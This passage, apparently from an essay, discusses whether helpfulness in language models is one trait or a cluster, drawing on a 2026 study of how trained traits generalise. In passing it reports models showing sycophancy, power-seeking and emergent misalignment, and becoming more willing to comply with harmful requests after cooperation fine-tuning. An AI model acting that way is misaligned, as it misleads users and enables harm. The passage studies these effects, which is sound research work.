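Fine-tuning on anything might shift a model's traits, and researchers have to exclude this less interesting explanation. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, strengthened 24 traits one at a time in three models and measured what happened to the other 23. They used instructions, examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 examples, and reinforcement learning. They also fine-tuned the models on neutral examples that targeted no trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, the neutral fine-tuning shifted traits about half as much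 as training for some other trait typically did. The model became less caring towards the user after the neutral fine-tuning, and even less caring after training for other traits.

Most of this general drift moved Qwen back towards the version its developers had trained into the chat assistant. The tracks of helpfulness may therefore decline together because the same stage of training created them, even if they are not one trait. Emergent misalignment is not simply this drift, because copies trained on correct answers to the same requests stay well behaved. But an experiment needs such a control to tell the two apart.

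### One trait, several or a cluster

If helpfulness were one property, training any of its tracks should change the others in fairly stable proportions. If the tracks were independent, training one should not change the others, apart from the effects of general wear from training and similarities in the data. Hunter and colleagues found a result in between, with a change in one trait changing the others about a quarter as much on average. The effects were also often lopsided, whereas if two traits depended on the same property, we would expect changing either to change the other. With fine-tuning, the effect of trait A on trait B was a poor guide to the effect of B on A (a correlation of 0.18), though it was a better one with reinforcement learning (0.56).

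Hunter and colleagues then looked at 19 of the traits to see which rose and fell together. Three groups accounted for about half of the variation and appeared in all three models. One contained sycophancy, narcissism, power-seeking and claims to superintelligence. Another contained agreeableness and caring about the user. The third contained honesty, humility, cooperation and respect for moral rules.

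None of the 24 traits is exactly a track of helpfulness, but the match is close enough to be useful. Volunteering what the man needs to know about his deadline looks most like caring about the user, while correcting his mistake looks most like honesty and the opposite of sycophancy. The two behaviours therefore belong to different groups. This fits a cluster in Schwitzgebel's sense, in which a model counts as helpful if it has enough of the typical tracks, better than a single property or a set of unconnected habits. The word "helpful" seems to cover parts of several smaller clusters, and the members of each are more closely connected to one another than to the rest.

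In language models, unlike in people, Schwitzgebel's stereotype of a helpful person may be one of the causes of the pattern, because models learn from writing in which people describe, praise and invent helpful characters. Hunter and colleagues tested a similar idea by asking Claude Opus 5.5 for the known correlations between human traits and using them to predict how the models would change. The correlation between prediction and result was only 0.32, and some predictions had the wrong sign. For example, fine-tuning for cooperation made the models less agreeable, less caring towards the user and more willing to comply with harmful requests, whereas human psychology suggests that a more cooperative person will be more agreeable and considerate.
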